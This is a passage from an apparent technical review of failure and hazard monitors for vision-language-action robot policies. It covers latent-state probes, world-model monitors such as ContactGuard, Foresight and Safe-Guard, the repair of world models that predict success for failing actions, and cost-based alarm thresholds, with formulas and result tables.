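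The design behind two rows of *SAFE*'s table largely rules out predicting the outcome from the task or the elapsed time. On the physical arm, every task had 30 successes and 30 failures, and all attempts at a task ran for the same time. The two-layer variant still reached 0.87 on seen tasks. In SimplerEnv, the episodes also ran to full length, and each robot had only one left-out task, so the 0.85 there is a within-task result. The probe must therefore pick up something about the particular attempt or its starting scene. On the physical arm, the fall from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones suggests that much of this signal is specific to the training tasks.

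*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) attached a failure detector to a frozen π0.5 and reports an AUC of 0.977 on 2,772 held-out simulated episodes, 135 of them failures. At its operating threshold, the detector flagged 80% of failures and 2% of successes, or about 108 true alarms and 53 false ones. It would be very useful if it performed this well among equally long episodes of the same task.

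### Monitoring without examples of failure

Collecting failures on a physical arm is slow and can cause damage. *VLA-FAIL* avoids this by using only the demonstrations from which the policy learned its tasks. It raises an alarm if the policy's latent states are unlike those from the demonstrations or if its successive plans are inconsistent.

The familiarity check has to deal with randomness in the policy. Many VLAs start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action chunk, so the same camera image can produce different latent states. *VLA-FAIL* feeds in one fixed sample of noise every time, which leaves the observation as the only thing that changes. For each position s in the chunk, it computes the mean μ_s and the covariance Σ_s of the last-layer features over all the demonstrations. While the robot runs, the score is

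d_t = max_s [ (f_s(o_t) − μ_s)ᵀ (Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (f_s(o_t) − μ_s) ].

Here o_t is the current observation, f_s(o_t) is the list of features for the s-th command, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The bracket is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average relative to the usual spread. For a single feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3.5 lies three standard deviations from the mean and scores 9, ignoring λ. With a standard deviation of 3, the same value scores only 0.25. The covariance also accounts for features that normally rise and fall together. The score is the maximum over the chunk, so one unusual position is enough to raise it.

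The other check uses the overlap between chunks. If a policy executes only the first R of the H commands in a chunk, the unused end of the old plan and the start of the new one cover the same moments. The disagreement is

c_t = (1/D) Σ_d (1/v_d) · (1/(H − R)) Σ_i | a^old_{R+i,d} − a^new_{i,d} |,

where a is the planned position of the gripper, d runs over its D = 3 coordinates, and i runs over the H − R overlapping commands. The divisor v_d is the range of movement in the new plan, with a minimum value so that a nearly motionless arm does not produce huge scores. A 2 cm disagreement therefore counts for more during a delicate insertion than during a long reach. Policies sometimes change plans for good reasons, so *VLA-FAIL* smooths the score heavily, giving each new value a weight of only 10%.

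The tests covered six physical tasks and two policies, with roughly 80 episodes for each combination. *VLA-FAIL* reports the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures detected. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores the share of episodes that failed, so these figures cannot be compared with *SAFE*'s AUCs. For the policy X-VLA, the average score across the six tasks is 0.91 with the familiarity check alone and about 0.94 with the plan check, whether alone or combined with the familiarity check. For π0.5, the averages are 0.72 with the familiarity check, 0.83 with the plan check and 0.77 with both.

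On these averages, adding the latent states did not improve the plan check, and for π0.5 it made the results worse. On π0.5's kitchen task, plan agreement alone scored 0.99, but adding the familiarity check lowered the score to 0.74. The case for combining them is that nobody knows in advance how a policy will fail. Plan agreement works best when the arm becomes jerky. The familiarity check is better at catching a robot that repeats the same useless movement, and it often raises the alarm earlier. Together they add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. *VLA-FAIL* acknowledges that both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

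### Training on the stretch before a failure

A detector that learns to recognise the result of a failure, such as a pot on the floor, is not very helpful for predicting one. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that *SAFE*'s labels encourage this, because many steps of a failed episode come after the mistake. For their own probe, VLA-TuG, they mark the time of each failure. They label every step of a failed episode up to that time 1 and every step of a successful episode 0. They leave the steps after the failure out of training, because labelling them 0 would train the probe to treat a pot on the floor as normal.

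VLA-TuG passes the averaged camera and instruction states through an LSTM. One output is the failure score, and another predicts the type of failure, such as a failed grasp, the wrong object or no progress. A third is trained to match descriptions of what the robot is doing, but removing it made no consistent difference to detection.

The released dataset contains 3,180 simulated episodes from two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and 1,537 of them are failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, watched the videos and assigned each failure one of ten types. It then used a slowed-down clip to locate the time of the failure. This is when the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent or, otherwise, when a human operator would take over. Labeling costs about one cent per failed episode.

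In Podolinsky and colleagues' main test, an alarm counts only if it comes at or before the failure time. They plot this early detection rate against the false alarm rate, up to a false alarm rate of 40%, and scale the area under the curve so that a perfect detector scores 100. A score unrelated to the outcome would get at most about 20. The results on unseen tasks were:

| What the test left out | VLA-TuG | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, two-layer |
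|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO tasks, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO tasks, GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, individual tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, combinations of skill and objects | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, whole skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Physical arm, individual tasks | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

The headline gain of "up to 30%" is the relative difference between 39.0 and 30.1 in the test that leaves out an entire skill, such as pushing buttons or stacking. This is the hardest simulated test and perhaps the most relevant to a general-purpose robot. In the other tests, the advantage is small or absent. On the physical arm, all three probes performed about as well as guessing.

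Comparing the labels gives better evidence for the idea behind VLA-TuG. When Podolinsky and colleagues trained the same network with *SAFE*'s labels, the score fell from 39.0 to 21.6 on unseen skills and from 47.0 to 31.3 on unseen combinations. On individual unseen tasks the score hardly changed, and for π0.5 on LIBERO it rose slightly. But *SAFE*'s own LSTM scored 30.1 on unseen skills with the same labels, so the labels can't be the only difference that matters.

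The new labels also don't control for task difficulty. They mark a failed episode as bad from its first step, and the test counts an alarm at that step as early detection. A probe could therefore score well by recognising tasks that the policy usually fails. Scoring the probe separately on each task would show how much of its performance depends on the robot's behaviour.

The failure times are uncertain, so Podolinsky and colleagues shifted them one and two seconds later and scored the detectors again. The ranking stayed the same on LIBERO-X, but on the physical arm, a one-second shift moved *SAFE*'s LSTM ahead of VLA-TuG.

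VLA-TuG predicted the type of failure poorly on new tasks. LIBERO-X had seven types after the researchers merged rare ones, so guessing gives a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the types) of 14%. At its first alarm on unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's balanced accuracy was 20% to 26%. The right type was among its top three predictions 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. On the physical arm, it predicted the right type 54% of the time on familiar tasks but 22% on new ones, where guessing gives 20%. An engineer who wanted a different response to each type of failure could not rely on these predictions in a new task.

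*FailureSpot* (2026) uses step-by-step labels for only 15% of the data, to reduce labeling work. It reports the best step-level AUC of the methods compared, for all three VLAs tested. When Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, they found much weaker early detection, with scores of 20 to 26 on unseen LIBERO-X tasks. No public code was available, so their version may differ from the original.

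### New scenes, new wording, new policies

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success rate on five LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to identify the steps shortly before a failure, and it reached an AUC of 0.972 within failed episodes. When they shifted the image sideways instead, without retraining the probe, the AUC fell to 0.689.

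Even the 0.972 is hard to interpret. Training and testing used the same tasks, starting scenes and random seed, so the probe may have recognised familiar episodes. Steps near a failure also tend to come late in an episode, so the probe may have detected progress through the task rather than signs of failure. The shifted-image result makes it less likely that the probe merely detected the black rectangle, but Mahato and Ren note that it may still respond to any degraded image. They propose testing on new starting scenes, seeds and kinds of disturbance, using failure times that have been checked.

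They also show that a probe with a good AUC can still be unusable as an alarm. On episodes with a normal image, the same probe issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode, though these covered only 2.6% of the steps. Some warnings may have been justified, since the policy often fails even with a clear view. But an arm that paused at every warning would stop about three times per episode.

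One remedy is to put such changes into the training data. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, ran the policies again, and used the new episodes both to train a *SAFE*-style probe and to set its threshold. They report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over nine threshold settings:

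| Setting | SAFE | With altered episodes | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The altered episodes helped everywhere, but for π0 on the physical arm, both probes did worse than declaring every episode a failure. That strategy can get a high F1 score when most episodes fail, so the comparison doesn't show that the probes are useless, but the improvement from 0.41 to 0.54 means little on its own. The physical training set for π0 also had only 44 ordinary and 32 altered episodes. A probe trained on many simulated episodes, with a threshold set on physical ones, did better than a probe trained only on the small physical set. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that performance may still drop when the robot encounters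 a change unlike those in the training data.

A new policy causes a more basic problem, because the internal values a probe was trained on no longer represent the same things. *SAFE* had to train separate detectors for its two SimplerEnv robots, since the two policies had different internal representations despite sharing an architecture. Retraining the probe takes little time, about seven seconds for VLA-TuG. Most of the effort goes into running the updated policy until it has failed often enough to provide new examples. *VLA-FAIL* avoids that step but needs another pass over the demonstrations, which took about an hour for one physical task.

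### Do the states register harm?

All of these detectors predict task failure, so they do not show whether latent states also carry information about harm. To study this, Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, showed three VLAs, each in two trained versions, 1,506 videos of household robots causing harm, such as dropping a mug, starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. The policies did not control the robots in the videos. Each policy received one frame at a time, always with the instruction "complete the household task."

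Vo and Phung measured how abruptly the latent state changed. If H_t is the state for the current frame and H_p the state for the previous sampled frame, about a tenth of a second earlier at time p, the rate of change is δ_t = (H_t − H_p)/(t − p). They compared this with the changes in calm frames from other videos, before any harm was visible:

Q_t = √( Σ_j (δ_{t,j} − μ_j)² / σ_j² ),

where μ_j and σ_j² are the mean and variance of the j-th number's rate of change in the calm frames. (In practice they add a tiny constant to each variance.) This is again a Mahalanobis distance, simplified to ignore correlations between the numbers.

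In all six versions and both video collections, Q rose in the vision and language parts of the network as the harm approached, and peaked when the harm became visible. The part that generates the commands responded less. But calm frames come from the start of a video, and later frames look different for many reasons besides the approaching harm. When Vo and Phung compared frames from the same second, the rise before the harm persisted in only one collection, while the peak remained in both.

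Motion was harder to rule out because a falling mug moves quickly across the image whether it lands on a cushion or shatters on the floor. Controlling for object motion and changes in appearance reduced the difference near the harmful event to about a third in the vision and language parts. In GR00T N1.7, the language part remained unusually active after the harm even with controls for elapsed time, visual change and type of danger. That model may therefore contain some information about harm, but most of the measured response seems to come from visible change.

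Vo and Phung also asked where the policies would move next. They rebuilt the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simplified simulation and calculated

R = (distance to danger before − distance after) / length of the movement,

so that 1 means straight towards the danger and −1 straight away from it. Movement towards the danger was the most common response for all three policies in the larger collection and for two of them in the smaller one. X-VLA moved towards, away from and past the danger about equally often in the smaller collection. This doesn't mean that danger attracts the policies, because there was no comparison with calm frames. A robot that has just dropped a mug was already working near the place where it fell. The results do fit a policy that carries on with its task whatever the vision and language parts register.

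The weak response in the command-generating part matters for building a hazard probe because *SAFE* takes its π0 features from that part. VLA-TuG uses the vision and language part, which looks like a better place to look for signs of danger, but its training labels are still about task failure. Only about 11% of the LIBERO-X failures in its dataset involve knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object, and no successful episode has a label for harm.

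A direct test would train a probe on hazard labels and then score it only on successful episodes, to see whether it separates the safe ones from the unsafe ones. Task failure could not explain a good result, because no episode in the test failed. The benchmark of Luo and colleagues produces plenty of safe and unsafe successes. To rule out a probe that only responds to motion, the test would have to use only the steps before anything starts to fall and compare attempts at the same task after equal times. In the coffee-can task, the probe would have to give a higher score when the gripper closes on the can with the bottle still on top than when it closes on the can after moving the bottle away.

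## Predicting the outcome of an action before it is executed

When the gripper reaches the coffee can, the camera images are the same whether the arm is about to lift the can or move the bottle off it. A monitor that uses only these images has to give both movements the same score. To tell them apart, it also has to use the commands sent to the arm and estimate their outcome.

Monitors of this kind mostly share one design. An encoder turns the current camera images into a latent state z_t. A world model P then predicts the next state from the current one and the first planned command. It repeats this step with its own prediction and the next command until it reaches the end of the plan:

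ẑ_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), then ẑ_{t+2} = P(ẑ_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), and so on.

Finally, a classifier scores the predicted situation, which researchers often call the imagined future. Some world models take in the whole chunk at once and predict only the situation at its end. The design makes good use of scarce labels because only the classifier needs examples that someone has marked as good or bad. A world model can learn from any recording of commands and the camera images that followed.

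### Checking a grasp before the gripper closes

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) applied this design to a single moment, the closing of the gripper. A poor approach can push a cup away or pinch only its edge, and by the time a camera shows the mistake, the robot has already disturbed the scene. The monitor predicts the outcome half a second before the gripper closes.

The encoder is DINOv2-S, a frozen general-purpose image network. It turns each of three camera images into a list of 384 numbers, and the monitor averages the three lists. The predictor is a small network trained on unlabelled recordings of the policy and of human operators. Its training includes predicting up to 30 frames ahead from its own earlier output, because small errors accumulate over long predictions.

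While the robot runs, the monitor works in four steps:

1. It scans the planned chunk for the first command that closes the gripper. If there is none, the robot carries on.
2. When the closure is 15 frames away, or half a second, the encoder processes the latest images.
3. The predictor rolls forward 30 frames under the planned commands, which takes it to half a second after the closure.
4. A probe turns the last predicted state into a probability of failure. If this exceeds the threshold τ, the arm stops with its gripper still open.

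The probe is a logistic regression:

P(fail) = σ(w · z̃ + b), with z̃ = (ẑ − μ)/s.

Here ẑ is the last predicted state, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each of its numbers in the training data, w is the learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ again maps the result to between 0 and 1. Each task has its own probe and about 250 labelled grasps. The whole calculation takes about 22 milliseconds, less than the time between two camera frames.

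An aborted grasp has no outcome, so nobody could say whether the alarm was right. In the live tests the robot therefore only paused for five seconds when the monitor raised an alarm, then carried out the rest of the chunk while the researchers recorded the result. They ran 50 episodes for each of four tasks:

| Object to grasp | Failed grasps flagged | Good grasps flagged | Balanced accuracy | Threshold τ |
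|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 90.0% | 0.487 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 87.5% | 0.022 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 87.8% | 0.519 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 86.0% | 0.613 |

For the cup, the detection rate is 22/25, or 88%, and the false alarm rate is 2/25, or 8%. But 25 failures are a small sample. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval for a share p observed in n cases:

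[ p + c²/(2n) ± c √( p(1 − p)/n + c²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + c²/n), with c = 1.96.

With p = 0.88 and n = 25, this comes to 0.829 ± 0.129, so the true detection rate could plausibly lie between about 70% and 96%, which means the monitor could miss as many as three failed grasps in ten or as few as one in twenty-five. The interval for the false alarm rate is about 2% to 25%.

Of the 24 alarms on cup grasps, 22 were genuine. Half of the cup grasps failed, so this share would be lower on a robot that fails less often. The box threshold shows that the probe's output is not a literal probability, because the monitor would stop the arm when the predicted chance of failure was just over 2%.

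Zheng and colleagues compared their monitor's AUC with that of simpler probes on the same episodes. One probe received only the current latent state, and another received the current state and the planned commands but no prediction.

| Object to grasp | Current state | Current state and commands | Predicted future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.829 | 0.875 | 0.960 |
| Box | 0.843 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
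| Pencil | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.904 |

The prediction helped a lot with the cup and the pencil but made almost no difference with the box and the towel. The monitor computes the prediction from images and commands it already has, so the prediction can't add information, but it can put the existing information into a form that a simple probe can learn to use from 250 examples. Larger classifiers that worked directly on the current state and the commands did not perform as well, though they might with many more labelled grasps. A detector built like *SAFE* scored between 0.763 and 0.899 on the same episodes.

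To test whether the score depends on the proposed action, the researchers took successful attempts, kept the camera images and changed only the commands. Substituting a chunk of commands from a failed attempt at the same task raised the predicted failure probability in most cases on every task, though in only 64% of cases on one of them. Moving the original chunk forward by a sixth of a second changed the probability by at most 0.05. The third change repeated the chunk's first command for one second, so the gripper would never close and the grasp could not succeed. This correctly raised the failure probability by 0.87 on one task, but raised it by only 0.02 on another.

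The monitor therefore responds to commands, but not always correctly. Zheng and colleagues made these changes only to recorded data, so nobody knows how the substituted chunks would have turned out on the robot.

The monitor covers only a short stretch of a task. It cannot predict that an object will slip out ten seconds later, and it needs a recognisable event, such as the closing command, to trigger it. Like most probes that read a policy's internal states, it predicts only task failure, so it would not flag a perfect grasp on the coffee can with the bottle still on top.

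### Following a long task

It is clear within a second whether a grasp has worked, but stacking six cubes takes 12 pick-and-place actions, and the same image can mean different things at different stages. An object lying on the table is normal before the grasp and after the command to place, but after the command to lift, it means that the gripper missed. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that takes in the whole sequence of predictions since the start of the episode.

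Their world model is based on V-JEPA 2-AC, whose encoder learned from internet video. They keep the encoder frozen and train a new predictor on robot recordings from each benchmark. Each time the policy proposes a chunk, the world model predicts the resulting latent state ẑ_t, a list of 1,408 numbers. The classifier D is a causal Transformer, a network that can relate each entry in a sequence to all earlier entries but not to later ones:

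s_t = D(u_1, …, u_t), where u_t = W ẑ_t + p_t.

The learned matrix W shortens the list, p_t encodes the step's position in the episode, and s_t is the failure score.

As in *SAFE*, the only labels are the final verdicts, here given extra weight to encourage early warnings. In a long task, there may be no well-defined moment when things went wrong anyway.

The three simulated benchmarks differ greatly in length. Here are the results beside those of *SAFE*'s LSTM variant, which Zhang and colleagues trained on the same tasks:

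| Benchmark | Mean steps in a successful episode | Foresight, balanced accuracy | SAFE, balanced accuracy | Foresight, AUC | SAFE, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Foresight leads clearly in balanced accuracy on the longest tasks. Its AUC is close to that of *SAFE*, which is slightly ahead on LIBERO-Long. The balanced accuracies are optimistic for all methods, because the researchers tried several alarm levels for each and reported the best result. (The alarm thresholds come from conformal prediction and change during an episode.) On ManiSkill-Long, Foresight's result also varied by about 0.10 between data splits, more than its lead over *SAFE*.

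These numbers are a poor measure of how early the warnings came. An alarm at any point in a failed episode counts as correct, even some time after the cube has fallen to the floor. The AUC uses the highest score in the episode, and the Transformer receives an encoding of each step's position, so elapsed time could again inflate the results.

Foresight does not need a policy's internal states, so one detector could in principle serve several policies. On a physical ReactorX arm, transfer between policies worked in only one direction. A detector trained on episodes of the policy π0.5 reached an AUC of 0.94 on episodes of ACT, a smaller policy, but a detector trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second detector did worse because its training data lacked recoveries. When told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, ACT tends to fail the task once it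 has missed the lion, whereas π0.5 may take the banana and then go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT may therefore classify an episode as a failure once the lion is missed.

The detectors did better when each was trained and tested on the same policy. Across four combinations of physical robot and policy, the AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. A variant that scored each step separately, without the history, stayed between 0.50 and 0.59, so the history is clearly important. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that the large world model is hard to run on a robot and may be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

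### Predicting hazards from imagined pictures

Shan and colleagues caused accidents on purpose to get examples of hazards, which demonstrations lack. Their software restores a saved state from a successful demonstration, alters the next chunk of actions and executes it. The gripper may open before anything supports the object, loosen slightly while carrying it, or keep pushing after reaching it.

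The label depends on what happens after the alteration rather than on the alteration itself, because the same commands can be harmful in one layout but not in another. When the researchers ran each of two fixed chunks of commands in 20 layouts of four simulated scenes, 79 of the 160 runs produced a contact.

A contact outside an intended grasp counts as a hazard if its impulse exceeds 0.005 newton-seconds within one 4-millisecond simulation step, an average force of 1.25 newtons. A drop counts if the object falls more than 3 cm within half a second of leaving the gripper, unless the release was planned. A general-purpose AI model reviewed the 6.8% of cases that these rules left ambiguous, and the team discarded those the model could not settle. Human annotators checked a sample from video and mostly agreed with the labels.

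The resulting dataset has 25,434 windows, each consisting of a moment, a proposed chunk and a label. Of these, 7,392 are hazardous, but only 126 involve a sharp object near a hand or an animal, so some of the most serious hazards have the least data. Nearly all the windows come from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

The risk module, Safe-Guard, takes decoded images of the predicted future along with its other inputs, while ContactGuard's probe takes only a predicted latent state. To produce the images, the software holds the proposed commands fixed, has the policy's video model generate only the frames that would follow, and decodes the last frame for each camera.

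Safe-Guard outputs a risk r_{t,k} for each command k and a risk r_t^cls for the chunk as a whole. The final score is the highest of these:

ρ_t = max( max_k r_{t,k}, r_t^cls ).

Suppose fifteen commands score 0.05, one scores 0.60, and the whole chunk scores 0.20. Then ρ_t is 0.60, above the main version's threshold of 0.35, so Safe-Guard rejects the chunk. An average would have hidden the one dangerous command. The whole-chunk score is meant to detect hazards that no single command reveals, such as an object that slips a little with each movement. Removing it lowered the share of hazards detected in the 300 test cases from 94.3% to 91.7%.

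Shan and colleagues then collected a blind set of 1,352 new windows from familiar tasks in new scenes. One trained version of Safe-Guard detected 567 of the 613 hazards and flagged 60 of the 739 safe chunks. The table compares Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy, averaged over three training runs, with that of other monitors trained on the same data. The last column covers four tasks that none of the monitors was trained on.

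| Monitor | Blind set | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint state and commands only | 74.4% | 60.6% |
| SAFE-style probe | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a fine-tuned vision-language model | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| Safe-Guard | 92.1% | 75.9% |

Safe-Guard scores highest in both columns, but its lead is far smaller than the drop in score from one column to the other. An earlier version, which scored 77.4% on the unseen tasks, detected only 63% of the hazards there and flagged about 8% of the safe chunks, so the drop comes mostly from missed hazards.

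The competing monitors are Shan and colleagues' own adaptations of the original systems. For example, their ContactGuard-style monitor predicts the end of the chunk in one step instead of 30. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the general approach than for how the original systems rank.

Safe-Guard also has trouble with types of hazard that are missing from its training data. When the researchers left out one type at a time, it detected an average of 61% of the hazards of that type. Training on collisions with objects prepared it fairly well for collisions with the table, 78% of which it detected, but training on objects released too early hardly helped it detect objects that slip gradually, and it caught 44% of those.

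Ten general-purpose AI models also judged the 300 test cases, without any special training. They received the camera views, the joint state, and the commands, with an explanation of every number. The best of them, GPT-6.1-Sol, reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 94.2% for Safe-Guard. GPT-6-Astra reached 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 63.3%. In the knife cases, the robot makes the same cut every time and only the position of the person's hand differs. Seven of the ten models flagged at least 86% of the safe cuts, apparently because a knife was visible.

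That comparison favours Safe-Guard, which had trained on thousands of similar hazards and had the predicted pictures. When GPT-6-Astra also received the pictures, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few examples, it reached 81.0%. On 200 windows from unseen tasks, it scored 74.4%, close to the 77.0% of the earlier Safe-Guard version. It detected 43 of the 57 hazards, compared with 36 for Safe-Guard, but flagged 27% of the safe chunks, compared with Safe-Guard's 9%. Safe-Guard's large lead therefore seems to depend on familiar tasks. However, the general models were slow, taking a median of 21 to 48 seconds per answer with these inputs.

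To measure what the imagined future contributes, Shan and colleagues retrained Safe-Guard with different inputs and tested each version on scenes left out of training. This is the balanced accuracy by type of hazard:

| Input | Contacts | Loss of support |
|---|---|---|
| Current views, joint state and commands | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| The same, plus the future under the proposed chunk | 91.0% | 87.5% |
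| Collision check with exact geometry, no learning | 90.2% | 51.3% |

The imagined future adds 2.6 points for contacts and 7.9 points for dropped or unsupported objects. Contacts depend largely on geometry, such as whether the commands take the gripper to where the table is, so the check with exact geometry finds most of them without any learned prediction. Whether a mug stays on its hook depends on grip, weight and balance, which the commands do not specify.

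The predicted pictures need to show the result of the specific chunk being checked. Pictures from the policy's ordinary planning, which Safe-Guard gets without fixing the commands, improved overall balanced accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 4.8 points for pictures generated under the proposed chunk. Even the pictures generated under the proposed chunk were not very accurate. They scored 0.214 on a standard measure of visual difference, where 0 is a perfect match, while simply copying the current frame scored 0.236. When the researchers supplied the true final frame from the simulator, balanced accuracy rose from 89.7% to 93.6%. Better pictures would help, but some hazards would still go undetected.

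### When the predicted future looks like success

A blurred prediction may still show that an object is falling. A more serious error is when the world model predicts a successful placement for a movement that will drop the object. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this error in released world models (*World Models Dream of Success*).

Cosmos Policy predicts future images and a value, a score that should be high when the task is going to succeed. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations from one group of LIBERO tasks and altered the commands from a certain moment on, for instance by opening the gripper early or tilting the wrist. They ran the altered commands in the simulator to see which ones failed. This gave them 484 failures and 1,196 successes.

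The released model assigned a value above 0.5 to 79% of the failures. Its average value was 0.601 for the failing commands and 0.603 for the original, successful ones, and its AUC was 0.497. The model's values hardly depended on the commands, which is a more serious problem than optimism.

An outcome predictor can fit its training data while ignoring the action. Suppose each situation x in the data appears with only one action, a = π(x), as in a set of good demonstrations. For any predictor f(x, a) that fits the recorded outcomes, define h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which depends only on the situation. The two predictors agree on every recorded example, so they have the same training error, and the data provide no basis for preferring the one that uses the action.

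When a pair of examples shows one action succeeding and another failing in the same situation, a predictor that ignores actions has to give both the same probability. Its best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per example under the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss on both close to zero. This argument does not prove that trained networks ignore actions, and Xu and colleagues offer it only as motivation.

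Their repair, CureWM, supplies such examples. They added 242 verified failures and 580 successful altered attempts, all from the LIBERO-Goal tasks, to the original 2,000 training records, then continued training without changing the model's structure or objective. The baseline in the next table had the same amount of further training, but only on the original data.

| LIBERO tasks | AUC, baseline | AUC, repaired | Failures valued above 0.5, baseline | Failures valued above 0.5, repaired | Successes valued at 0.5 or less, baseline | Successes valued at 0.5 or less, repaired |
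|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.495 | 0.743 | 79.6% | 30.2% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Spatial | 0.522 | 0.629 | 64.0% | 47.7% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| Object | 0.466 | 0.587 | 53.9% | 37.4% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.483 | 0.493 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

On the Goal tasks, the repair clearly reduced the share of failures that the model overrated, but it also caused more false alarms. Three further training runs were less successful and left 38% to 43% of the failures with a value above 0.5. The improvement was smaller on the Spatial and Object tasks. In the LIBERO-10 row, the model overrated few failures, but it also gave low values to nearly all the successes, so a low share of overrated failures is not enough to show that the model predicts outcomes well.

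How the training failures arose also mattered. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 failures that the policy produced itself, with the same successful examples for both. The average gap in value between successful and failing actions was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. However, the test failures also came from altered demonstrations, which gave the first model an advantage.

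For a physical test, they used Ctrl-World, a model that generates video, and a Franka arm that picks up a cup and places it. They had recorded how each action sequence really ended, so they could check whether the predicted images were closer to the successful or the failed ending:

s(a) = d(ẑ(a), failed ending) − d(ẑ(a), successful ending),

where ẑ(a) is the encoded prediction for action sequence a, and d is the mean squared difference between encoded images. If s(a) is positive, the prediction looks more like the success. For 15 sequences that had failed on the arm, the diagnostic classified 13 predictions as successes before the repair and 6 after it. The scores for successful sequences hardly changed, so the model had not simply become more pessimistic.

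Three people who did not write the paper then judged the predictions without knowing which model had produced them. By majority vote, the predictions for 8 of the 15 failing actions looked successful before the repair, and none did afterwards. These judgments confirm the direction of the change but suggest that the diagnostic exaggerates the problem. The diagnostic only measures which of two endings a prediction is nearer to, so it may count a prediction as a success when a person would find it unclear. With only 15 cases, the 95% interval for the human figure of 8 in 15 is about 30% to 75%.

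A monitor can correct for some of this optimism. Its classifier is trained on predicted futures paired with real outcomes, so it can learn that a certain success-like prediction usually precedes a drop. This requires the predictions for good and bad actions to differ. If a change in the commands doesn't alter the world model's prediction, a classifier that receives only the prediction cannot detect the change. This may explain ContactGuard's weak response on one task to a gripper that never closes.

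Safe-Guard is less exposed to errors in its imagined pictures because it also takes the commands as direct input. The pictures also change with the commands. Across 2,000 pairs of command chunks, with both chunks in a pair starting from the same state, the more the simulated outcomes differed, the more the pictures generally differed (rank correlation 0.71). Shan and colleagues still see a risk in using one video model for both the policy and the monitor, because if the model cannot represent a hazard, the policy may propose the dangerous movement and Safe-Guard may accept it.

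Repairing a model can also damage the policy when the same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions, as in Cosmos Policy. On RoboCasa, another set of simulated household tasks, one version of the repair improved failure detection but reduced the policy's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training raised it to 26.

Another option is to check the world model before relying on its prediction. Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, studied a small model that a planner uses to choose actions in two simple simulated tasks. They measured how each layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. When the encoder represented the goal correctly but the predictor did not respond to it, planning almost always failed.

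Walker and colleagues set the threshold for their check on ordinary episodes. Before anything moved, the check flagged 72 of 250 attempts to reach distant goals in the block-pushing task PushT, and all 72 failed. In the other task, it flagged 125 of 250 attempts, and about 4% of those flagged succeeded. The false alarm rate on ordinary episodes was at most 1%. Neither task involves a robot arm, and they leave open whether the check would work for other kinds of world model.

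## Setting the alarm threshold

Suppose Safe-Guard, the hazard monitor of Shan and colleagues, gives a proposed chunk a risk score of 0.30. Whether the arm should stop depends on how often chunks with that score end in an accident, and how bad the accident would be compared with a needless stop.

### Weighing a missed hazard against a needless stop

Let p be the probability that a chunk causes a hazard. Let N be the cost of a needless stop, and M the extra cost of an accident compared with stopping in time. Executing the chunk has an expected cost of pM, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)N. Stopping is cheaper if

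p > N / (N + M).

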